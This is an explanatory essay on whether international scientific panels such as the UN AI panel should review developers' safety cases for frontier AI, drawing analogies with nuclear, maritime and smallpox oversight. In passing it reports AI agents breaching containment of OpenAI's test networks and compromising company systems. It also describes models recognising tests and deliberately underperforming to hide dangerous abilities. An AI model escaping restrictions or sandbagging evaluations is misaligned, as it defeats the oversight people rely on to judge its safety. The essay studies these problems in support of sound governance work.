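# The role of international scientific advisory bodies in evaluating AI safety cases

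## Scientific panels, national AI institutes and safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write them, and some researchers think the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models ("developers") should too. An international scientific panel is a group of experts, appointed by or on behalf of several states, that assesses scientific evidence and gives advice but does not make law. The United Nations General Assembly established one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Such panels summarise research for governments, but it is unsettled whether they should also help judge developers' safety cases.

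The question became pressing in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents did this after getting past the network restrictions on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology, according to Dickinson's UN News article *AI explained*. At the September 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

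### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim the developer has to justify, and the scope is the setting in which the claim holds.

In a safety case for a road bridge, the claim might be that lorries of up to 40 tonnes can cross it with no more than a tiny, stated chance of collapse in any year. The argument is that each girder can bear well over the heaviest load that traffic could put on it, and that inspectors would find a crack long before it became dangerous. The evidence is load tests, steel certificates and inspection records. The setting is the weight limit, the number of lanes and the inspection timetable. If the council starts letting 60-tonne lorries across, the safety case no longer covers the bridge, even though the bridge itself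 hasn't changed.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million a year. The developer supports this with an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks the capability. The developer lists the capabilities that would be dangerous and offers test results to show that the model has none of them, together with reports from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The sketch includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people put around a model, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed that margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for the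 models of 2024.

The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise. The developer's claim also has to be about outcomes, so showing that it followed a recognised standard or ran the best available tests would not be enough unless it could explain why doing so makes the risk acceptable.

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so. Defence, aerospace and self-driving cars adopted them later. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little empirical evidence of their efficacy and that such evidence is hard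 to produce. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics think they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very difficult to write and to review. For a scientific panel, the difficulty of review matters most, because some people would like panels to review safety cases.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and controllability cases

Developers already publish documents that are easy to mistake for safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its most capable systems. It typically lists dangerous capabilities, a threshold for each, and the safeguards the developer will add when a model crosses that threshold. A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to describe the model, the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. A test result is narrower still, because it covers only how a model performed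 on one test under specific conditions, such as how many tasks it solved on a hacking test.

A safety case can draw on all of this material and adds the reasoning. If a system card reports a model below every threshold in its developer's framework, the developer has kept to its own plan. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case would also have to justify the plan by explaining why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release in the way proposed. It would have to address ambiguous evidence too. For example, a low score on a hacking test does not by itself show whether the model cannot hack or the testers failed to bring out its full ability.

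A controllability case is a safety case whose main claim is that people can keep the system within authorised limits, notice when it departs from them, and stop or correct it. A developer whose model is too weak to do serious damage has less need of one, because it can rely on an inability argument. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe, and they added that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. A controllability case has to rule out something close to what the UN Panel calls loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its brief on the OpenAI incident, the Panel uses that term for situations where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or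 stop an autonomous AI system.

### The bodies that might review one

| Body | Who appoints it | What it produces | Does it see unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | UN General Assembly | Annual reports and shorter thematic briefs | None reported |
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government commissioned the chair; some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have seats on an advisory panel | A periodic synthesis of research | None reported |
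| EU scientific panel of independent experts | European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Scientific advice to the EU's AI Office, and alerts about systemic risks | None reported |
| National AI institutes | Each national government | Tests of advanced models and research on their risks | Some do, where developers and governments allow it |
| International network of those institutes | Member governments, through their institutes | Shared methods and joint testing exercises | Only through its members |
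| Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR | No public authority; they are private organisations | Tests, investigations and reviews of developers' claims | Some do, by agreement with the developer |

The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Its findings don't need UN approval, and it informs governments without prescribing policy. The Panel issued its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and plans the next annual report for May 2027, when governments meet in New York for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It publishes thematic briefs faster, and released the one on the OpenAI incident on 21 September 2026, within about two months of the last events it describes.

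The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, to chair it after the AI safety summit of November 2023. Its writers work towards consensus and can record dissenting views where differences persist, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* (2026) notes that more than 100 experts wrote the second edition, which appeared in February 2026 and made no specific policy recommendations. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the two efforts share some leadership.

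The EU's panel differs from both because it serves an authority with legal powers, the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel's experts took up their posts in June 2026. Since a special meeting on 9 October, they have supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model breached containment, and to say whether any of them affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

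That leaves national institutes and third-party evaluators as the bodies with some access to models before release, largely by permission. For a time in 2026, the US government blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety testing. It lifted the block in October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's report on the UN Panel's findings. These countries therefore have a reason to want an assessment they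 can share. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the UN Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), but this is much weaker than a right to see a model or a developer's evidence.

### Summarising, setting criteria, giving an opinion, deciding

A proposal for a panel to "evaluate" AI systems can refer to four different jobs. The imaginary model above, with a claimed chance of less than one in ten million a year, helps to distinguish them.

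A panel that summarises research would report what scientists know about, for example, how well capability tests predict the harm a model can do after public release. It need not mention any company's product. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report do this work now.

Setting criteria means deciding what a good safety case must contain or achieve, such as tests by outsiders or a risk ceiling of one in ten million. These decisions depend partly on science and partly on judgements about how much risk other people should bear, on which experts have no special authority. CNA reported that in October 2026 around 400 scientists, including Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking capabilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents.

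To give an opinion on a safety case, an advisory body reads one developer's argument and evidence for one model and publishes a finding on whether the evidence supports the claim. The opinion is not binding, so the developer could still release the model immediately after an unfavourable one, though it would have to explain itself to customers and governments.

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, which may be a company's board or a regulator. The decision-maker can permit, delay or forbid the release. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and decides, but the practice doesn't require one body to do both, so an advisory body could give opinions for years without having the power to decide.

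As of late November 2026, no international panel is publicly known to have a mandate to review a developer's safety case. The furthest the UN Panel has gone is to examine a single incident at two named companies, after the incident had ended. The Panel used the companies' own disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research, and it gave decision-makers options without recommending any.

In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which urges UN members to explore creating an institution able to set standards and enable verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). In November, at a meeting convened by the French president, a group of governments and seven companies backed independent assessments, with a public directory for results that are not sensitive. The French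 presidency set out no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the day after the meeting, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Two weeks later, at the close of a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree on a framework within a year and to set up independent oversight, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The closing text is a political appeal, not an agreement, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, where companies develop most of the advanced models worth reviewing.

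## The view that panels should assess the science and not particular systems

The most cautious view is that a panel should report what scientists know about AI and leave decisions about particular models to others. Guterres has described the UN Panel this way. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he told the members that an earlier UN advisory body had done policy-oriented work, while theirs was scientific, "a disciplined foundation that others can build on" (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). When the Panel launched its *Preliminary Report* in July, he said the science was now available and that what to do with it was "up to all of us" (UN News, 2026).

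The argument for this view is that judging particular systems could damage a panel's credibility. A panel cannot compel anyone to act, so its influence depends on whether governments that distrust one another all believe its reports. A general finding, such as that AI models can sometimes recognise a test, does not embarrass any particular company. A finding that one American company's safety case is inadequate could cost that company money, and would give the company and perhaps its government a reason to attack the panel. If the panel instead found the safety case adequate and the model later caused a disaster, people would trust the panel less on everything else, including research summaries unrelated to that model.

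The UN Panel has already faced one such attack. Four days after the panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

### Radiation, climate and farming

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the United Nations University, uses history to argue for keeping assessment separate from regulation. Its main example is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the General Assembly created in 1955. Experts nominated by 31 member states evaluate the sources of radiation, how much people receive and its effects on them. The committee does not set safety standards or weigh the benefits of nuclear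 power. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to shape standards. The paper credits this division of labour with keeping the committee trusted for nearly seven decades.

Governments approve the summaries for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. This gives 195 governments a stake in the result, and IPCC assessments later provided the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. The procedure is also slow and brings political negotiation into a scientific text. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final version of an international assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008. More than 400 experts had taken part, and their reports advocated ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture.

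Velasco and colleagues conclude that separating assessment from regulatory authority "consistently enhances credibility". Their cases support only a weaker claim, because none of the bodies they examine in detail both assessed the science and regulated an industry, which leaves nothing to compare the separated ones with. The radiation committee also has a narrow subject and steady money from the UN's regular budget, and either might explain its standing. The agricultural assessment had no regulatory power but still lost the support of major governments, which Velasco and colleagues attribute to economic interests and entrenched policies. Perhaps panels lose support when their conclusions are unwelcome, whatever their legal powers. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, so this is not a fully independent view of how the UN designed its Panel.

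A panel can also be too detached from politics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He thinks institutions decline when they lose that balance. On this reasoning, a panel whose reports were scientifically sound but didn't help anyone make decisions would also be at risk of decline.

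Some AI company leaders have also wanted a panel without powers. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) took the IPCC as its model. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their panel would avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority and would begin purely as a fact-finding exercise. In other respects, they wanted more than the UN later created. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property well enough for them to share detailed information with it, and it would help produce measures of AI's abilities and risks where no agreed ones existed.

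Developers have an interest in a panel that cannot block their products. The arrangement could still benefit the public, because a company may disclose more to a body that can't punish it. Nobody set up the panel in that form, so it is hard to know whether companies would have been more open.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly set the UN Panel's mandate in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also covers the Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting on AI governance. Member states asked the Panel for scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel presents these in one annual report, which is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and includes "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". It may set up working groups and "consult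 informally with external experts". The preamble limits all its work to non-military matters.

Negotiators had earlier discussed a broader role. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which drew together consultations with member states in January and February of that year, described a panel that would also assess capabilities, do horizon scanning, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and initiate research on gaps in countries' capacity. A March draft still mentioned capabilities and "timely and adaptive outputs", according to *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). None of this wording is in the final text. The omission may mean little, since drafters cut phrases for many reasons. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not seem to feel bound by it, as its *Preliminary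 Report* (2026) describes its mandate as covering "the state, risks and capabilities of AI".

The final wording would probably allow a thematic brief that compared published safety cases. A published case is a document about risk, and the tests and arguments in it are at least partly research. Because the Panel may analyse research as well as synthesise it, its members could show which cases rely on an inability argument and where the evidence falls short of the claim. The Panel has written about named products before. Its *Preliminary Report* has a box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and its September brief examined OpenAI's agents. The Panel also plans a brief on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, and safety cases would fit naturally there.

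Such a brief could not include recommendations. The Panel could find that a developer's tests do not rule out a model hiding its abilities, but it could not tell the developer to delay the release. The distinction is small, because most readers will infer the advice from the finding. The Panel has not always kept to it. Its report states that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is hard to read as anything except a policy recommendation.

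A shortage of material may be the bigger obstacle, because developers mostly publish safety frameworks and system cards, which usually lack the reasoning that makes a safety case worth comparing with another. Timing could also be a problem. The resolution, read literally, puts thematic briefs inside the annual report, but the Panel takes it to allow briefs "in addition to the annual report" and published its brief on OpenAI separately. If member states insisted on the literal reading, the Panel could publish a comparison of safety cases only once a year, and developers might have replaced the models by then.

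The Panel would find confidential safety cases much harder to use. The resolution does not forbid the Panel to receive one, but there are no rules on which of the 40 members could read it, how staff should store it or how much the Panel could publish about it, and no developer has a duty to send one. Under the clause on informal consultation, a developer's engineer or an official from a national AI institute could presumably talk to members about an unpublished case, which might help them make a general finding more precise. But the Panel's job is to write public assessments of existing research, guided by "scientific credibility and rigour", and readers could not check a conclusion that relied on a document they would never see.

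The Panel would therefore need a new decision by member states before it could regularly review confidential cases, demand documents from developers, run its own tests (which would be new research), or advise for or against a release.

Even then, the limit to non-military matters would cause difficulties. The Panel understands this limit to exclude malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain, yet it lists malicious use by non-state actors among the subjects that need better scientific evidence. The Panel could therefore discuss a developer's claim that a chatbot would not help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not a claim about the same chatbot in a state's weapons programme. Both claims may concern the same capability, and a developer might well support them with the same test results.

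### Whether member states would extend the mandate

The UN Panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The most obvious time for states to set them is the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under the resolution, states may then reconsider the Panel's terms of reference as part of a review of the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital technology. Before that session, the co-chairs of the May 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations among governments on priorities for international AI governance, and the results will feed into the review.

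Agreement will not come easily. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the draft, whose title concerns support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and Brazil, China and India voted for it (72news.ru, *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026). The two outlets disagree on whether there were 47 or 42 abstentions. The full Assembly will vote in December.

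Some of the 57 may have been voting against the sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, rather than against the Panel. Even so, the draft affirmed little more than the UN's central role in discussing AI, alongside respect for human rights. A proposal to let UN experts read American and Chinese companies' confidential documents would require far more of the same governments. Anyone who wants to use the UN Panel will have to work within its current mandate for at least the next year.

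### What the Panel has found about testing

The present mandate still allows findings that matter to safety cases. In its *Preliminary Report*, the UN Panel describes a lopsided state of knowledge, in which the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Leading developers restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The Panel contrasts this with the rigorous independent assessment of medicines and aircraft, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on developers' goodwill.

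Handing over all the data would not be enough, because the tests themselves have weaknesses. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that can also deceive might then deliberately underperform so that its abilities look less dangerous than they are. Agents are a further problem because they use tools and work unsupervised for long periods, and the Panel considers the methods for assessing them underdeveloped. It thinks evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because tests of the model alone miss too much.

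A reviewer can use these findings even if the Panel has never heard of the model under review. In a safety case, a "defeater" is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the evidence for it. The developer of the imaginary free online model from the previous section argues that the model could not help anyone to cause mass deaths, because it scored badly on tests of the relevant knowledge. The Panel's report gives a reviewer two possible defeaters. The model may have detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability, or it may do much better with the software tools that real users will connect to it. The developer has to produce evidence against both or make a more modest claim.

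General findings can also show a reviewer what to ask for. The Panel describes a technique in which developers or researchers train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can assess such a program for a closed model only if the developer gives a trusted evaluator deeper access. A reviewer who knows this will be more cautious when a developer reports reassuring results from its own honesty detector. The Panel cannot determine from published research whether the detector works on that particular model.

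### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has done the same kind of work for longer, outside the UN. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute helped produce the full report and is listed as the secretariat in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a national institute that tests models already works closely with an international scientific assessment.

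In October 2025 the Report's chair and two lead writers ended its purely annual schedule by announcing the first Key Update, a shorter publication that covers recent developments between the main editions. Their article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), cited research on how long a software task AI systems could complete with 50% reliability, with length measured by the time a person would need. Between January and August 2025 the length for the best systems rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A government relying on the January report would have had a badly outdated picture by the autumn.

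Key Updates partly address the complaint that scientific panels are too slow, though they cannot keep pace with individual releases. They also show the limits of this kind of assessment. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra protections in 2025 because the models might help people develop biological and similar weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues do not judge whether the protections were good enough, which a safety case for any of those models would have to address.

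### Definitions, thresholds and criteria for evidence

A wider version of the view would have panels provide shared tools for judging safety cases but leave the judging to others. Morse and colleagues, writing for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative while governments were negotiating the UN Panel, proposed a working group on capabilities and risks. Its main tasks would include producing an agreed definition of risk and suggesting thresholds for evaluating both. They wanted a broad definition that included malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and suggested that assessments consider how securely a developer deploys a model and in what setting.

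The group would have 15 to 20 outside experts, no more than three with ties to industry. It would draw on the work of national AI institutes, and Britain's institute could serve as vice-chair on behalf of the others. It would report every six months and could publish extra reports on urgent topics. Above it, a council of 40 member states would approve the Panel's annual report and could change the wording if two-thirds of them agreed.

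The General Assembly did not adopt this structure, but the UN Panel can set up working groups as it sees fit, so it could create something like the proposed one now. It lacks the council, however, so there would be no body of governments to adopt a threshold if the working group suggested one.

Others have since asked for something similar. The 400 scientists who wanted an international body to set containment standards came from 34 countries and argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Report. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, Guterres spoke of building "comparable assessments and common terminology", according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

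A panel that confines itself to science can set some criteria but not others. Whether a low test score is good evidence that a system lacks an ability is a scientific question. Experts can say what testers must have done for the score to be informative, and they can revise the answer as research improves. Deciding whether a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of catastrophe is acceptable requires a value judgement. A panel can explain what developers would have to do to meet different risk ceilings, much as the UN Panel offered options after the OpenAI incident, but governments should choose the ceiling. The thresholds that Morse and colleagues had in mind could be of either kind. Setting the level of hacking skill that calls for further tests is close to a scientific matter, while setting the level that forbids release is a political one.

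### Whether general findings reach a decision about one model

One objection to this view is that general findings do not affect decisions about particular models. Suppose a company's directors must decide by Friday whether to release a model. The UN Panel has told them that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, but their own engineers say this model shows no sign of it. The directors cannot ask the Panel whether the engineers are right, and if they want to release the model, they have an incentive to believe them.

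The OpenAI incident lends the objection some support. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that researchers had long warned of the three conditions that came together in it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Those practices were known without any new scientific assessment, yet one company did not follow them when it set up one series of tests. However, the incident is poor evidence about the influence of the Panel's own reports, because the Panel published its first only on 1 July, the same summer as the breach.

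Shared criteria are the best reply to the objection. Suppose a panel proposed that a low score should count as evidence of inability only if the testers had tested a version of the model without its safeguards, given it the tools that users will have, and looked for signs that it recognised the test. A developer would address these conditions in its safety case, and a reviewer would check each one. Before Friday, the directors would then learn facts about their own model, for instance that the engineers had never tried it with a web browser.

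Radiation safety already works this way. The UN committee assesses what radiation does to people, the International Atomic Energy Agency draws on its findings when writing standards, and national regulators license particular reactors. Engineers at a plant therefore work within limits based partly on the findings of a committee that has never inspected it.

AI has no counterpart to the Agency, so each regulator or company could at first choose whether to adopt a panel's criteria. The criteria would also go out of date faster, because a testing method that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next, whereas the effect of a given dose on the human body does not change from year to year. The panel would have to revise its criteria about as often as the Key Updates appear.

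Criteria could also bring back the rule-following that safety cases were meant to replace. A developer might treat the panel's criteria as a checklist and neglect a danger the panel had not thought of. Posing the criteria as questions to the developer and requiring it to argue that nothing important is missing would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The reply therefore works only where somebody applies the criteria to the evidence. To check whether the testers gave the model a web browser, for example, a reviewer needs the test records, which the developer holds. Where a regulator or national AI institute can obtain those records and make the company listen, a panel that confined itself to science and criteria could influence release decisions with little risk to its own authority. Elsewhere, the developer would be applying the panel's criteria to its own system.

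## The view that panels should review individual safety cases and publish advice

A panel could also apply the criteria itself and publish a non-binding opinion on one developer's safety case. Directors facing an imminent decision about their model would then have an outside view of it, and the public could read the same opinion.

The first argument for reviewing safety cases internationally is that a model can put people at risk in countries whose governments had no say in its release. A model that a company trains in California may soon be answering questions in hospitals in Kenya and Portugal. In its brief on the OpenAI incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a failure of AI agents in one place could spread to other organisations and countries. It suggested that AI safety may now concern the shared security of states as well as how companies govern themselves.

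Most of the governments concerned cannot check a developer's claims, and even rich ones worry about this. Before a meeting of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary wanted a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. Several campaign groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what companies declare about themselves, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If a bloc of 27 countries with its own AI law is in this position, a small state is unlikely to manage the work alone, whereas one opinion published by an international panel could serve all these governments.

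A panel's opinion also leaves the decision with whoever already had the authority to make it. Governments that would never let an international body forbid a release might still accept published advice, because they could disagree with it. International experts already review individual cases in other fields, so there is some evidence about how well such reviews work.

### Sweden's nuclear waste repository

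In March 2011 SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, applied for a licence to bury spent fuel deep under the municipality of Östhammar. Its application included a safety case, SR-Site, covering the long period after the repository is sealed. The Swedish government asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency to organise an international review. According to the agency's report, *The Post-Closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012), the agency regularly organises such reviews of national projects, and the report presents the review team's consensus view.

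The government asked the reviewers only for a statement on the "sufficiency and credibility" of SR-Site for the licensing decision at hand, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains in the foreword. Others were to decide whether Sweden should have nuclear power and whether Östhammar should accept the waste.

Sweden has run nuclear reactors for decades, yet it still wanted outside help. *Terms-of-Reference for an International Peer Review*, from Sweden's radiation safety regulator, SSM, explains that the country's authorities had no technical support organisation of their own and relied mostly on a network of academics and consultants from several countries. In the 1990s an earlier regulator had carried out two safety assessments of the disposal method under review, and the Nuclear Energy Agency had organised a review of one of them. If a country with this much experience needed outside experts,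 countries that have never trained an advanced AI model will need them too.

The reviewers worked from SR-Site and sent SKB further written questions. One questionnaire covered principles and good practice for safety cases. The company answered it point by point, referring the reviewers to particular sections of its reports for details such as why the assessment should cover a million years after closure. Swedish environmental groups now host these answers online, so this part of the exchange was evidently not secret.

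*The International Peer Review under Aegis of the OECD/NEA* (Pescatore, 2014) reports that the review took about a year. The team presented its results in Stockholm on 13 June 2012 and the next day in Gimo, a small town in the municipality that would host the waste. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had intended the review to help the public as well as the government.

Dalton (2012) reported in *NEA Peer Review Praises Sweden's Repository Plans* that the reviewers found SKB had given a "convincing" illustration and technical basis for the repository's feasibility and long-term safety. The review did not settle the legal question, and in January 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government against approval unless SKB could resolve doubts about corrosion of the copper canisters. The government did not approve the repository until 2022. The court's objection is a reason not to treat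 one favourable review as final, even when good reviewers have had a year to work.

The Swedish example therefore supports part of the proposal by showing that foreign experts can read a long, technical safety case, answer a limited question about it and leave the decision with the national government. But the government had invited them, the company cooperated and the answer was welcome, so the example does not show what happens when reviewers publish a finding that a powerful company or its government dislikes.

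### Ballast water treatment

Ships take in seawater for stability and discharge it at another port, along with the organisms living in it. Some ships have treatment systems that kill these organisms with chemicals, which may also harm sea life, the crew or the ship. Under a 2004 international convention, every such system needs approval from the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In 2005, IMO's environment committee agreed to set up a technical group to evaluate the systems and advise the committee, according to IMO's *Methodology for information gathering and conduct of work of the GESAMP-BWWG* (2017).

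The group belongs to GESAMP, a pool of marine scientists with nine UN sponsors. Linders (2013), who chaired the group, writes in *The Methodology to Evaluate BWMS for Risks to the Environment* that it has been a standing group since 2006 and considers whether a system poses an unreasonable risk to the environment, human health, property or resources.

Only a member government can make a proposal, so a manufacturer cannot submit its file directly. In an early circular, IMO told governments that they must also submit a document with all the non-confidential data on the chemical, so that interested parties could supply relevant information. This helps the reviewers, because a competitor or another government may know of a study that the manufacturer left out.

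The way IMO handles confidential information may be the most useful part of its process for AI. Its committee agreed that all information on safety and environmental protection, including a chemical's toxicity and what becomes of it in the environment, should count as non-confidential, according to the report of the committee's 55th session. A company can still protect other parts of its design. Similarly, an AI panel could let a developer keep its training methods secret but require it to let the panel publish the results its safety claim depends on. The rule would need exceptions, because some AI safety results are dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help other people do the same.

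Governments can also challenge the scientists. At the same session, the committee accepted the group's replies to written comments. Some delegations had concerns about another matter, so the committee sent the group a Norwegian document and asked for its views. An AI panel would benefit from similar exchanges, since without them outsiders could attack its reports and the panel would have no agreed way to answer.

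IMO says explicitly that the group only advises and that the organisation itself decides on approval. Still, the group advises a body whose approval the convention requires. Unless states created an equivalent body for AI, the influence of an opinion on a model would depend on national regulators, customers and the press. The ballast example may therefore overstate how much influence advice would have for AI.

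GESAMP's structure partly answers the worry that judging products would damage a panel's general scientific work. It runs the ballast group alongside other working groups under a single executive committee. The UN Panel can also set up working groups, so a separate group could handle safety cases under its own rules if member states extended the Panel's mandate. This separation would not remove the danger, because a leading AI company has much more power to attack a UN body than a manufacturer of ballast equipment does.

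### Research with live smallpox virus

Two laboratories are authorised to keep live variola virus, which causes smallpox. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other is at the VECTOR centre in Koltsovo, Russia. A committee advises the World Health Organization (WHO) on what researchers may do with the virus. In one respect this case is closer to AI than the other two examples, because the laboratories belong to rival powers and an accident at either could kill people anywhere.

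Researchers propose experiments, and a scientific subcommittee decides whether to approve them. According to the WHO report of the committee's 16th meeting, all the approved proposals involving live virus in 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work. The committee also covers safety and security inspections of the two sites and rules for passing viral DNA to other researchers. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* explains that the committee reports each year to the World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, and that the reports appear online. At least one WHO meeting report has an annex on the research proposals, so some public scrutiny is possible even for work on one of the most dangerous viruses known.

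The committee has sometimes been more permissive than governments. Walgate reports in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that in 2004 it voted to let researchers in the United States and Russia genetically engineer the smallpox virus for the first time, by adding a gene that produces a green glow and so speeds up drug screening. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee made at least six other recommendations, including one that would have allowed laboratories around the world to work with fragments of up to a fifth of the viral genome. All the recommendations still needed WHO's approval. The next year, governments responded with grave concern to the American plans to engineer the virus, according to a campaign group's briefing reproduced in Global Health Watch's *4.09 Smallpox eradication*.

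People who work on smallpox drugs may have judged the benefits differently from governments whose citizens would share only the risk. AI researchers on a panel could likewise accept a danger that the public would not, which is one reason to leave the final decision to someone else.

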